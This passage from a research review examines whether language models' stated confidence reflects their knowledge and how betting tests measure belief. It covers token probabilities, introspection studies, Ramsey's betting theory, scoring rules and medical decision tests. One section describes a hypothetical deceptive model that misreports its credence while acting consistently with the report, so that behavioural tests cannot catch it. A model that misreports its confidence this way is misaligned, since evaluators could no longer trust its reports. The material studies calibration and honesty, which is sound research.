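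One weakness of AUROC is that it rises when a test mixes very easy questions with impossible ones. Psychologists adjust for this with the M-ratio, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the subject does the task. A value of 1 means confidence captures all the information behind the answers. Liu and colleagues report values of about 0.62 to 0.92 for the stated confidence in Dai's study, and about 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities in another study. The second study used open models with fewer than 9 billion weights, so the difference may be partly due to the choice of models.

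### Stated confidence against token probability

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares these two kinds of confidence on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. Four models answered in a few words and added "certain" or "uncertain". The researchers got the token-based verdict by averaging the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and counting the model as confident if the average was above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that worked best on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each verdict was correct, meaning "certain" with a right answer or "uncertain" with a wrong one. The last column, calculated from the models' accuracy, shows what a model would score by always reporting "uncertain".

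| Model | Right answers (%) | Stated verdict matches (%) | Token verdict matches (%) | Constant "uncertain" matches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 29.6 | 45.1 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 29.9 | 62.6 | 71.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 40.2 | 51.8 | 65.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.3 | 52.5 | 67.4 | 57.7 |

Ni and colleagues concluded that models perceive the limits of their knowledge better through token probabilities than through words. The evidence is weaker for the two small models, whose token verdicts beat a constant reply by only about two points (last column). Much of the gap between token verdicts and verbal reports arises because the cut-off adapts to a low success rate, while the models said "certain" far too often. The same caution applies to their finding that models judge themselves better on rarer questions, such as naming a child of a celebrity's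 parent. The two GPT-3.5 models got only 13% and 15% of these right, so a constant "uncertain" would have been right about as often as the token verdicts were.

Across individual answers on Natural Questions, stated confidence and token probability had a rank correlation of only 0.22 to 0.37, so they are far from interchangeable. Studies differ on which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) contrasts Ni and colleagues' result with a 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues, who found stated scores better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. The 2026 paper reports that the better measure can depend on how researchers compare the two, even for identical answers.

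In recent results on small models, token probabilities are a better guide than stated confidence, though often still a poor one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models and found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token-based confidence for the same answers. Gemma-3-4B, which was right 15.7% of the time, had an ECE of 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probability. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion weights report nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time if the prompt only asks for a percentage. The larger Gemma 3 27B does much better. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for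 its stated confidence, against an AUROC of 0.75 for token probability. Direct comparisons are scarcer for the strongest commercial models, because users cannot see token probabilities for most of them.

### What post-training changes

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This post-training makes it possible to ask a model how confident it is, since a model without it may simply continue the text. It can also raise the confidence that models report. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models rarely express doubt because the people whose preferences guide the training dislike hedged answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Kalai and colleagues of how grading can also encourage guessing. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer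 or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Post-training can alter token probabilities too, because it no longer rewards the model only for matching how often words occur in text. Direct comparisons have found small effects on discrimination. Shrivastava and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B ranked its answers slightly better before chat training than after, both by stated confidence and by token probability. In work by Cacioli that Liu and colleagues review, Llama 3 models had nearly the same discrimination before and after instruction training, with a slightly lower M-ratio afterwards. If training made every probability more extreme without changing the order of the answers, these measures would not detect it, but calibration would suffer. That might explain why Tian and colleagues found stated scores better calibrated than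 token probabilities.

Developers can also directly train a model to report how likely its answers are to be right. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the model scores best on average by putting all its probability on the token for 67%.

### Accurate reports without self-knowledge

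*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. A person who writes "I'm fairly sure" has usually checked her memory, but a model can produce the phrase because it suits the sentence. This would explain why models' reports are often badly calibrated.

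Accurate confidence reports don't prove that a model can tell what it knows. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on questions about capital cities and 40% on questions about the birthplaces of minor musicians, and its accuracy matches both figures. Its reports are calibrated, and they discriminate between questions it is more and less likely to answer correctly, but an outsider who knew which subjects are hard could have made the same reports.

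Shrivastava and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B's probabilities were a better guide to which of GPT-4's answers were correct than GPT-4's own stated confidence. They took GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions and ranked them by the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answers to the same questions. They scored each ranking by measuring GPT-4's accuracy on the top-ranked answers at every possible cutoff and averaging the results. A random ranking would score 73.5%, GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5% and Llama 2's probabilities scored 82.1%. Llama 2 was the weaker model and had no access to GPT-4, but questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another.

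To show that a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, a researcher has to show that its reports are accurate and that they predict its own behavior better than they predict a similar model's. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts and found that each did this better than another model trained on the same facts. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two models differ in many ways. A model's reports and behavior may match because both come from the same training, so the comparison needs a second model that is almost a copy of the first.

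### The test on knowledge of language

Song and colleagues chose grammar because they could measure what a model has learned without asking it. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not, for example "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The direct measure of a model's preference for sentence S1 over S2 is

Direct = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

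The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better, labeled 1 and 2, and compared the probabilities of the two labels. To cancel any preference for the first position, they used a prompt p1 with S1 first and a prompt p2 with S1 second:

Report = ½ [ log P("1" | p1) − log P("2" | p1) + log P("2" | p2) − log P("1" | p2) ]

The researchers used eight wordings, some of which asked about one sentence at a time. They tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers that training started from. For every pair A and B, including each model with itself, the researchers correlated A's reports with B's direct preferences. For this analysis they used only 294 of the 1,048 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which almost all models and methods agreed. If A has privileged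 access, its reports should match its own preferences better than they match the preferences of its near-copies.

A model's reports did not match its own preferences any better than they matched those of a similar model. The models understood the task, since they chose the grammatical sentence well above chance in both their reports and their preferences. But the correlation between reports and preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Across different models, it was somewhat higher when the two were more alike. After the researchers controlled for similarity, reports matched a model's own preferences slightly less well than expected. A second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences, and gave the same result.

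The study is strong evidence that asking a model about grammar does not reveal the probabilities it uses to write, but weaker evidence that models cannot introspect at all. The pairs that differed only in their random start were all OLMo 2 models of 7 or 13 billion weights without instruction training, which are unlikely to be good at reporting on themselves. Song and colleagues also say that larger, closed models might behave differently.

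The result doesn't settle whether models can report which facts they know, either. A useful report about a fact has to predict whether the model will recall it, which could be possible without tracking the probability of any particular string. Two near-copies of a model also have almost the same grammar, so neither has much private knowledge of it. They may differ more in which rare facts they can recall.

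### The test on facts

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a version of the test closer to factual knowledge. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer questions from the MMLU exam set correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers concluded that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate, and these two figures cannot show whether either model had learned anything about particular questions. The researchers' other comparisons support the conclusion better. They found no advantage for self-prediction in further model families or when models had not been trained to predict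 correctness.

Such comparisons can also hide private knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a model can predict another's success largely from its own. On factual questions that only one of the two answered correctly, a probe on a model's own activations predicted its success better than a probe on the other model's, with a gain of about 5%. There was no gain on mathematics. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion weights. For facts, then, a model contains some information about its own success that an outsider lacks. The study used probes to find this information, however, and a model may not draw on it when asked whether it knows a fact.

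### Signs of self-monitoring

The best evidence that reports draw on internal states comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating. When the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying from another high-confidence trial did not have this effect. In a version with a shorter prompt, they blocked the position that produces the rating from directly accessing the question and answer. This made no more difference than blocking an irrelevant position, but blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings.

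So the model forms an assessment as soon as the answer is complete, before any request for a rating, and later retrieves it. Experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small gave broadly similar results. The assessment also reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Song and colleagues' test might miss this kind of self-monitoring because it measures agreement with string probabilities.

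This evidence rules out the simplest imitation explanation, in which the model makes up a suitable number when asked. It does not establish privileged access, since Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether another model could predict Gemma's success equally well. The model's assessment also depends only on the text so far, so it would be the same if a person had typed the same answer in the same place. Stated confidence resembles recognition in this respect, because the model judges whether an answer fits the question and needs no record of how it produced the answer.

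## How does a betting test measure belief, and what does it assume?

A model can report 95% confidence in a wrong answer without penalty. A betting test adds a penalty for being wrong, and the risks the model takes are used to infer its credence. Philosophers and economists developed the method for people, and most of its known weaknesses were found long before anyone tried it on a language model.

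### Reading credence from odds

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" to measure how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* and nothing otherwise. If a person's credence (her degree of belief) that he wrote it is c, the ticket is worth c dollars to her on average. If she cares only about average winnings, she will buy it at any price below c dollars and sell it at any price above that.

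Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, call a bet fair for a person if she is willing to take either side of it. Her betting rate is then

betting rate = C / S

where C is the price of a fair bet and S the prize. Someone who would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at 80 cents has a betting rate of 0.8, and the betting interpretation takes this number to be her credence. Since nobody bets on everything she has an opinion about, the more plausible version refers to the bets she would be disposed to accept.

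People also have a practical reason to keep their betting rates consistent with the laws of probability. Suppose someone would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell her both. She pays $1.20 and receives $1 whether or not it rains, so she is sure to lose 20 cents.

### The value of money and the taste for risk

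Ramsey thought the method sound in principle but inexact, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people enjoy gambling while others dislike it. For example, a person who has $100 and whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth would pay at most $38.20 for a ticket that pays $100 if a proposition is true, even if her credence in it is 0.5. Her betting rate would be only 0.38. For a ticket that pays $1, she would pay up to 49.9 cents. Small stakes remove most of the distortion caused by the changing value of money, but they also give her little reason to think carefully, and a mild dislike of gambling may be enough to make her refuse.

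Ramsey's solution was to measure the value of the prizes before measuring belief. The tester starts with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself and believes to degree one half, such as a coin landing heads. The person believes it to that degree if she prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind which prize goes with heads and which with tails. The tester then offers her a choice between a toss for prize A or D and a toss for prize B or C. If she is indifferent, the difference in value between A and B equals the difference between C and D. Enough of these comparisons produce a scale of value.

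To measure her credence c in any other proposition, the tester looks for a certain prize of value v that she finds exactly as good as a gamble on the proposition. If the gamble yields a prize of value h when the proposition is true and one of value l when it is false, then

v = c·h + (1 − c)·l, so c = (v − l) / (h − l)

With values of 60, 100 and 0, her credence is 0.6. Ramsey called propositions like the one about the coin "ethically neutral", and Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* later developed a version of the theory that doesn't need such propositions.

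Both versions still need a person whose choices are consistent enough to yield a scale. In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his theory and instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. On that reading, a number derived from the choices of a person or a program is a credence only so far as the theory fits those choices.

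The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held the more modest view that betting rates measure credences but are not the same thing as credences. This avoids the odd conclusion that a person who refuses all bets has no beliefs. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that it does not make the measurements any better, because a person who dislikes betting will still give a misleading rate.

### Bets that change the belief or the fact

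Ramsey also saw that offering someone a bet may alter her opinion, just as putting a charge into an electric field to measure it can change the field. Rabinowicz and Eriksson consider this a deeper problem than those raised by risk or money. They distinguish the offer's effects on the fact from its effects on the evidence.

Offering someone a bet can change the fact she is betting on. A person may be confident that she will fall asleep tonight, but if she bets on it, she may lie awake trying to win. The offer can also change her evidence. If a bookmaker who may know more than she does offers her a bet on a horse, his offer is a reason to doubt the horse. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb reply that the second case is harmless, because her betting rate still matches her credence after hearing the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the tester wanted to know her credence before the offer.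 They add a case that the reply doesn't cover, in which a bookmaker reveals which side of a bet she must take only after she accepts it. She cannot tell whether his knowledge favors the proposition or its negation, so her credence stays the same, but she would be unwise to accept at odds that match it.

Roughly, then, the highest rate at which a person should bet on A is

P( A would be true if she made the bet | she has the opportunity to bet )

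This equals her credence in A only if the opportunity tells her nothing about A and the bet has no effect on it.

Bets on a person's own actions cause another problem. Suppose an evening at home is worth $5 more to someone than a run. If she is offered a $50 ticket that returns $100 if she runs, she will buy it and run. If the ticket costs $2 and returns $4, she will stay at home. The price is half the prize in both cases, so she has no single betting rate for running. Wolfgang Spohn used an argument of this form to conclude that people have no subjective probabilities for actions they are currently deciding on.

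A bet cannot change who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, so a test on settled facts avoids the problem with sleep. But the bet might still change the model's belief, as in the bookmaker example. A question with a heavy penalty for errors resembles a trick question, so the model might become less confident in "Darwin". A bet on whether the model will answer a question correctly is also close to a bet on the model's own action, because the stakes might lead it to think for longer.

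### Answering or abstaining under a penalty

The simplest betting test for a model lets it decline to answer, as in the earlier Darwin example, where a penalty of three points made answering worthwhile only above a credence of 0.75. If a right answer still earns one point and declining earns nothing, the penalty that matches any threshold t is t/(1 − t), because

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

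which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of credence. Declining always scores 0, so a model should answer where the number is positive.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Credence 0.60 | Credence 0.80 | Credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
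| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

One decision gives only an upper or lower bound on the model's credence. A tester can narrow the range by repeating the question at several thresholds. If a model names Darwin at a threshold of 0.75 and declines at 0.9, its credence in that answer should lie between the two.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding such a rule to the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. (They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", as in the first row of the table, where guessing is always the better strategy. Simply telling a model to answer only if it knows may not work. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday with that instruction, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

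Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold. If models aren't told the penalty for wrong answers, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers will argue about which penalty is right. If every question states its threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated figure. They call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

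*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. A right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the expected score from answering is c − t. At a threshold of t = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. A model with poor access to its own credence could therefore fail the test by misjudging that chance, even if the payoffs mattered to it.

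### The size of a stake

A bettor who can choose how much to risk reveals more than one who can only accept or refuse. Consider a market in which a contract pays $1 if some answer is right and costs m dollars. A bettor whose credence p is higher than m should buy, and how much she buys depends on her utility. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth and she spends a fraction f of it on contracts, she chooses f to maximize

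p · log(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) · log(1 − f)

The first term covers the case in which she wins and the second the case in which she loses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly criterion. If her credence is 0.5 and the price is 0.25, she stakes 0.25/0.75, or one third, of her wealth. Starting with $90, she spends $30 on 120 contracts and ends up with $180 if they pay out or $60 if they don't.

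A tester who sees the stake can calculate the bettor's credence as p = m + f(1 − m), so a stake of one third gives 0.5. This requires the extra assumption that the bettor has logarithmic utility. A bettor who maximizes expected money stakes everything whenever her credence is above the price. If her credence is 0.3, she stakes all $90, and the formula gives 1. A more cautious bettor with a credence of 0.5 might stake one sixth, from which the tester would infer 0.375.

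### Scores that reward the true credence

Instead of inferring a number from choices, a tester can ask for the number and score it. Suppose a model with credence p reports r. Under squared error, its loss is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong. The expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when r equals p, so squared error is a proper scoring rule. Absolute error looks similar but has a different effect, as the expected losses at a credence of 0.7 show.

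| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A tester who scores a model by absolute error would reward overconfidence, because the model does best by claiming certainty whenever its credence is above one half.

Proper scoring rules also assume that the forecaster tries to minimize its expected loss. A developer can enforce this by training the model on the score, as in *ConfTuner*, because training adjusts the weights to improve the score. If the rule appears only in a prompt, a bad score doesn't change the model.

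### What is a point worth to a model?

A person in a betting experiment usually takes real money home. A model only reads text about dollars or points, and winning or losing them has no consequence for it after the conversation ends. It may still act as if the points mattered, because its training rewards following instructions and doing well on tests. The payoffs then work as an instruction about how cautious to be, so the result depends on both the model's credence and how well it follows instructions. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight when told what threshold to use. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold.

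Even if a model does pursue some goal consistently, a tester who doesn't know the goal cannot read the belief off a choice. Suppose a model declines to name Darwin when an error costs three points. Its credence may be below 0.75. It may also have a credence of 0.9 and treat an error as ten times as bad as a right answer is good, since 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 is below zero. The same difficulty arises in medicine. If a missed illness costs M and a false alarm costs F, a doctor should diagnose illness when

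p > F / (F + M)

A doctor who diagnoses an illness may think it 60% likely and consider a missed illness and a false diagnosis equally bad, or may think it only 20% likely but consider a missed illness nine times worse than a false diagnosis.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, resolve the ambiguity by treating the probabilities that models report as their real beliefs, then calculating which penalties for errors would best explain the models' diagnoses. This recovers only ratios, such as how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, because multiplying all the penalties and the randomness of the choices by the same number leaves the predicted diagnoses unchanged. All the models they tested had trouble both describing the penalties that fitted their decisions and adopting penalties given in the prompt.

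This is a reason not to assume that a model acts on the payoffs a tester states. But the calculation depends on the reported probabilities. If a model reported 20% while acting on 60%, the researchers would wrongly conclude that it gave too much weight to avoiding a missed illness. Ramsey designed his procedure to avoid this problem by measuring what the subject values before measuring what it believes. However, the procedure requires prizes over which the subject has stable preferences, and it is unclear what those prizes would be for a model.

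### A test that assumes no utility

Studies of people can usually assume that their subjects prefer more money to less. No assumption about a model's utility is as safe, so in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a test that doesn't need one. They ask whether any roughly rational decision maker could hold the model's reported probabilities as real beliefs and still make the model's choices. Pal and colleagues had already checked whether models bet in the same direction as their reported beliefs, but did not formally define how closely the two should match.

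"Roughly rational" has an exact meaning here. Such an agent chooses action a with probability q(a), and these probabilities maximize

Σ q(a) · EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a under the agent's beliefs, and C is a strictly convex function that makes the choices partly random. One choice of C gives the softmax rule, with expected utilities in place of token scores. Another describes an agent that weighs expected utility against departing from a default way of behaving, as many methods of post-training do. The utility can be anything, as long as it depends only on the action and the truth. If it could also depend on how a case is described, then any behavior at all would count as rational.

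Two conditions follow from this definition. Yamin and colleagues call the first sufficiency. Write p for the reported probability, a for the action and θ for the truth, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Then

a ⊥ θ | p

which means that once we know the report, the action carries no further information about the truth. Equivalently, P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p). Suppose a model reports a 30% risk for each of 200 patients and diagnoses illness in half of them. If 40 of the 100 diagnosed patients are ill and only 20 of the others are, the model's decisions draw on something that its reports leave out. The reports don't have to be accurate. If 60 patients in each group were ill, the reported 30% would be badly calibrated, but the condition would hold.

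The same test could apply to factual questions. Among answers that a model gives a 70% probability, the ones it bets on should be right no more often than the ones it declines to bet on.

The monotonicity condition requires the model's actions to shift systematically with its reports. For each action, let d(a) be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. For any two reports p < p′, the condition is

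Σ q(a | p) · d(a) ≤ Σ q(a | p′) · d(a)

As the reported risk rises, the model should move toward actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. Suppose d is 1 for "ill", 0 for "healthy" and one half for "no decision". If the model diagnoses illness 10% of the time and makes no decision 20% of the time at a reported risk of 20%, then multiplying each action's d by its share and adding the results gives 0.2. If those shares are 50% and 30% at a reported risk of 60%, the sum rises to 0.65. The researchers don't need to know the true values of d, because they search for any set of values that makes the sum rise across the whole range of reports. A model violates the condition only if no set works.

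A model that diagnosed illness less often as its reported risk rose would also pass, because its choices would suit an agent that wanted to misdiagnose people. The condition shows whether actions shift in a consistent direction as beliefs change, but a tester has to look at the choices themselves to see whether that direction is sensible.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025, on four tasks. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes were based on patient data. The tasks on fever and colic in crying infants were based on statistical models that a pediatrician had built. For each task, they sampled 200 patients and ran each case five times.

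One prompt described a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with certain findings on his electrocardiogram, and asked for the probability that he had the illness. Another prompt, in a separate conversation, gave the same description and asked whether the model could decide and what it would decide if it had to. The possible actions were "ill", "healthy" and no decision, and the prompt mentioned no points or penalties. Using separate conversations prevents the stated probability from influencing the decision, which is hard to do with people because they remember what they have just said.

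The sufficiency condition failed in all 16 combinations of task and model, counting the two settings of GPT-5 separately. In each one, the actions carried information about the patient's condition beyond the reported probability, according to a statistical test. To measure how much, the researchers trained one predictor of illness on the reports alone and another on both the reports and the actions. The table shows the percentage by which adding the actions reduced the squared error on new patients. A negative number means that adding them increased the error.

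| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that reports imperfectly summarize what guides the models' decisions, but that the gaps are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, since knowing the action reduced the error by 5–6% for GPT-5 and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. But on the heart disease task, it reduced the error by 18% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek-R1. The averages are also uncertain because there were only four tasks, and their 95% intervals for those two models include zero.

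Random variation in the reports could explain part of the failure. Suppose a model has accurate credences of 0.4 that each patient in one half of a group is ill and 0.6 for each patient in the other half, but sometimes reports 0.5 for patients in either half. If it diagnoses illness only when its credence is above 0.5, then among the patients for whom it reported 0.5, 60% of those it diagnosed will be ill, compared with 40% of the rest. The condition fails even though the model reports its belief as well as it can. The models' repeated reports on the same patient did vary, with an average standard deviation of about 0.10. A tester could reduce the problem by averaging many reports for each patient before comparing them with the decisions.

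Miscalibration cannot explain the failure, because the actions still carried extra information in all 16 cases after the researchers adjusted the reports to match the true rates of illness.

Results were better for monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, the choices moved steadily with the reported risk, and the whole 95% interval was above zero. Six more, including all four models on diabetes, were compatible with a weaker version in which the sum may stay level between neighboring groups of reports. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated the condition, and by a small amount.

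Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the reported probabilities changed about as much as they did between repeated runs of the ordinary prompt. These models may already have been giving their best estimates, or the promised score may not have influenced them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Llama 4 Scout's reports shifted by 0.22 (root mean square), more than twice its normal variation, so its reported probability depends heavily on how the tester asks.

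A further check tested whether the models' reported risks followed the laws of probability. For example, the risk reported for a patient of unknown age should equal the average of the risks reported for each age group, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each group. The models typically departed from this rule by much more than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one.

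### Why passing cannot prove sincere belief

Yamin and colleagues prove that a test using only reports, actions and outcomes can establish nothing beyond sufficiency and monotonicity. They show that an agent that believes the reported probabilities and behaves exactly as the model does exists if and only if both conditions hold. For this result, they allow C to be convex without being strictly convex.

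But a deceptive model could produce the same data. A model with a credence of 0.9 could report 0.5 and consistently choose as if its credence were 0.5. Both conditions could then hold, and nothing in its output would reveal the credence of 0.9. The researchers acknowledge that the test cannot rule out this sort of deception. They describe a pass as a failure to refute the report rather than confirmation of it.

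A pass doesn't establish the size of the credence either, even for a model with no tendency to deceive. A model could always report half its credence, so that 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.6 becomes 0.3. Each report would still correspond to a single credence, so the action would add no information once the report is known. The reports would also stay in the same order, so the choices would still move in the right direction. The model would pass both tests even though every number it reported was wrong by a factor of two. To detect the error from its choices, a tester would have to know what the model gains and loses by each action, which the method was designed to avoid assuming.

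## Do models bet and act in line with what they say they believe?

Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks mentioned no payoffs. In other experiments, researchers gave models a price, a penalty or a budget, or let them ask for help, and compared what the models did with how confident they were. Some of these experiments tell us more about factual knowledge than others. A model may have learned who wrote a book before it bets on the answer, but it can't have learned the outcome of a future event. A bet on another model's answer mainly tests what the bettor expects of that model.

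### Bets on future events

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small).

They first checked that the models could bet sensibly. Each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin, in a market that put the probability of heads at 25% or 75%. The best bet was $100 on the underpriced side to maximize expected money, and about $33 on that side to maximize expected logarithmic utility. GPT-4o and both Gemini models gave the exact answer every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral were exact for expected money but $8 to $21 off for logarithmic utility. Llama chose the right side but the wrong amounts, and Gemma chose the wrong side in two of its four bets.

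The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. All the questions opened after the models' training data ended, so no model could have stored the answers. The researchers asked each model for a probability and computed a version of P(True). In another prompt, they gave the model the market's probability and told it to form its own estimate and bet accordingly.

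If a model's own probability is above the market's, the side it believes in is "Yes", and if it is below, "No". Every model bet on the side it believed in at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets, on average, than bets of zero would have been. The models' choices of side under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 90%, so they weren't choosing at random.

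### Does the market price explain the gap?

One objection is that the price is itself evidence, like the bookmaker's offer in Rabinowicz and Eriksson's example. A model that reported 80% may reasonably lower its estimate when it sees a market at 45.4%. Suppose it gives its own probability p a weight w and the market's probability m the remaining weight. Its new estimate is

p′ = w·p + (1 − w)·m, so p′ − m = w(p − m)

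For any positive weight w, p′ lies on the same side of the price as p. If w is a quarter, the estimate falls from 80% to 54%, and the Kelly stake out of $100 falls from $63 to $16. Moving part of the way toward the price therefore explains smaller bets but not bets on the opposite side.

If the model fully adopts the market price as its own estimate, neither side of the bet has an advantage. Because the prompt required a bet, the model would have to pick a side arbitrarily, and its choice would match its earlier report about half the time. Random variation in its estimates would have a similar effect on questions where it nearly agreed with the market. These explanations could account for a match rate of 60% or 70%, but not easily for the GPT models' rates below 50%.

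A bettor can sometimes have good reason to bet on an event even when its own estimate is below the market price. Suppose that, starting from 50%, a model's evidence supports 60% and the market's independent evidence supports 70%. Together they support about 78%, since the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1), so the model should bet on the event at the market's price of 70%. But at least 100 people had forecast each Metaculus question, and they had more recent news than the models, so the models probably knew little that the crowd did not.

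The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The example that Pal and colleagues print for logarithmic utility includes one worked calculation, and it ends in a bet on "Yes". A model that imitated it would bet on "Yes" too often. A tester could separate these explanations by asking the model for its probability again after it has seen the price, then comparing that figure with the bet. Pal and colleagues consider it plausible that the confidence measures miss the belief the model acts on, and also plausible that the model has no fixed belief.

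### Searching for help and giving way to users

Pal and colleagues' other two experiments concern the models' own answers. In one, the models answered 400 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, such as which sport besides football Jim Brown excelled in at Syracuse University. In a separate conversation, each model got the same question and a search tool. It was told that the tool would return reliably correct answers and that it should search only if it was unsure. The researchers sorted the questions into ten groups by the model's confidence and calculated a rank correlation between confidence and the rate of answering without a search. A value of 1 means that the rate rises from each group to the next as confidence increases.

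The correlations were mostly positive but moderate. They were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's P(True). Models often failed to search even when their measured confidence was near zero, although there was no penalty for searching.

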